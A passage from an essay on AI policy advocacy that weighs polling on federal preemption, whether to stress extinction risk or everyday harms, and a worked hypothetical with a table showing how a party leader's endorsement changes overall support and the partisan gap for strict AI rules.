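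Toscano and Stone, whose institute opposes preemption, chose which quotations to test. They say they worded their questions as neutrally as possible, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the industry. A more moderate quotation from Andreessen might still have done much better with respondents.

The same survey includes a randomized experiment on how taking a position on AI affects a politician's support. Each respondent read that a Democratic or Republican candidate held a certain view on AI, and said whether this made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Even Republican-leaning voters reacted badly to Republicans who supported preemption in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, though they favoured such candidates in the states where he did worst. People are poor at predicting their own votes, but if these answers are accurate, the Republicans who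 can most safely disagree with Trump on preemption come from his strongest states.

### How the message affects the choice of speaker

Advocates also disagree about whether to talk about extinction or everyday harms, and the choice affects who should speak. A teacher can describe what chatbots do to homework, and a union official can talk about layoffs, but neither has special authority on whether AI could escape human control. People would probably want to hear about that from a scientist or someone who has worked at an AI company.

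Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour emphasising everyday harms, cite research from the 1940s which found that conversations with respected people in their own communities influenced voters most. Leicht would use narrow organisations that represent a real group, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Alfour wants advocates to tell everyone plainly about the risk of extinction, but his evidence comes from private briefings with lawmakers. Officials who have time to ask questions may respond well to a warning that has little effect on people who see it while scrolling on their phones.

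People who give strong warnings also need to choose their words carefully. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down.

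### If a popular party leader endorsed strict rules

Suppose a popular party leader endorses strict AI rules in a hypothetical country where her supporters make up 40% of voters, her opponents 40%, and independents 20%. Before her endorsement, 60% of each group favoured strict rules.

| Share in favour of strict rules | Before | Strong cue that repels opponents | Strong cue that doesn't | Weak cue |
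|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 60% | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Opponents | 60% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Independents | 60% | 60% | 64% | 61% |
| **All voters** | **60%** | **60%** | **69%** | **61%** |
| **Gap between supporters and opponents** | **0** | **40** | **20** | **6** |

If the cue is strong in both directions, the leader wins over many voters but total support doesn't change. Support among independents stays at 60% because it rises 12 points among the third who like her and falls 6 points among the rest, who dislike her. A third is realistic for some leaders. AIPI (2026), a research and advocacy group, found that 34% of independents viewed Trump favourably, compared with 83% of Republicans and 7% of Democrats. If the cue is weak, total support rises by only 1 point, but the issue stays nearly as bipartisan as it was.

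Evidence on which column is most realistic is mixed. Some experiments have found that a party's endorsement repels opponents more than it attracts supporters. But Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* summarises a randomized experiment in which the typical Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill he endorsed, while his opponents would give up about $33 a month in savings to resist one. This suggests that, at least for Trump, an endorsement attracts supporters about twice as strongly as it repels opponents.

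The leader's party also matters. In summer 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. If a leader's endorsement of more regulation raised that share by 12 points in the leader's own party and lowered it by 6 in the other, a Republican's endorsement would narrow the gap from 22 points to 4 (74% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans), while a Democrat's would widen it to 40 (92% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans). The average of the two parties would be 72% either way. Advocates who want to avoid a partisan split therefore have more to gain from a Republican's endorsement, though a Republican may be harder to persuade.

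Whether the gap matters depends on how a country makes its laws. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes to get through the United States Senate. Suppose the leader's party has 52 senators. A strong cue might turn the other party's voters against her bill, so that all 52 of her senators support it but only 3 from the other party do, and it fails with 55 votes. After a weak cue, she might get only 45 of her own party but 17 from the other, and the bill would pass with 62. In Britain, a governing party with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its own laws, so the strong cue would probably be enough, at least until the other party won an election and repealed the law.
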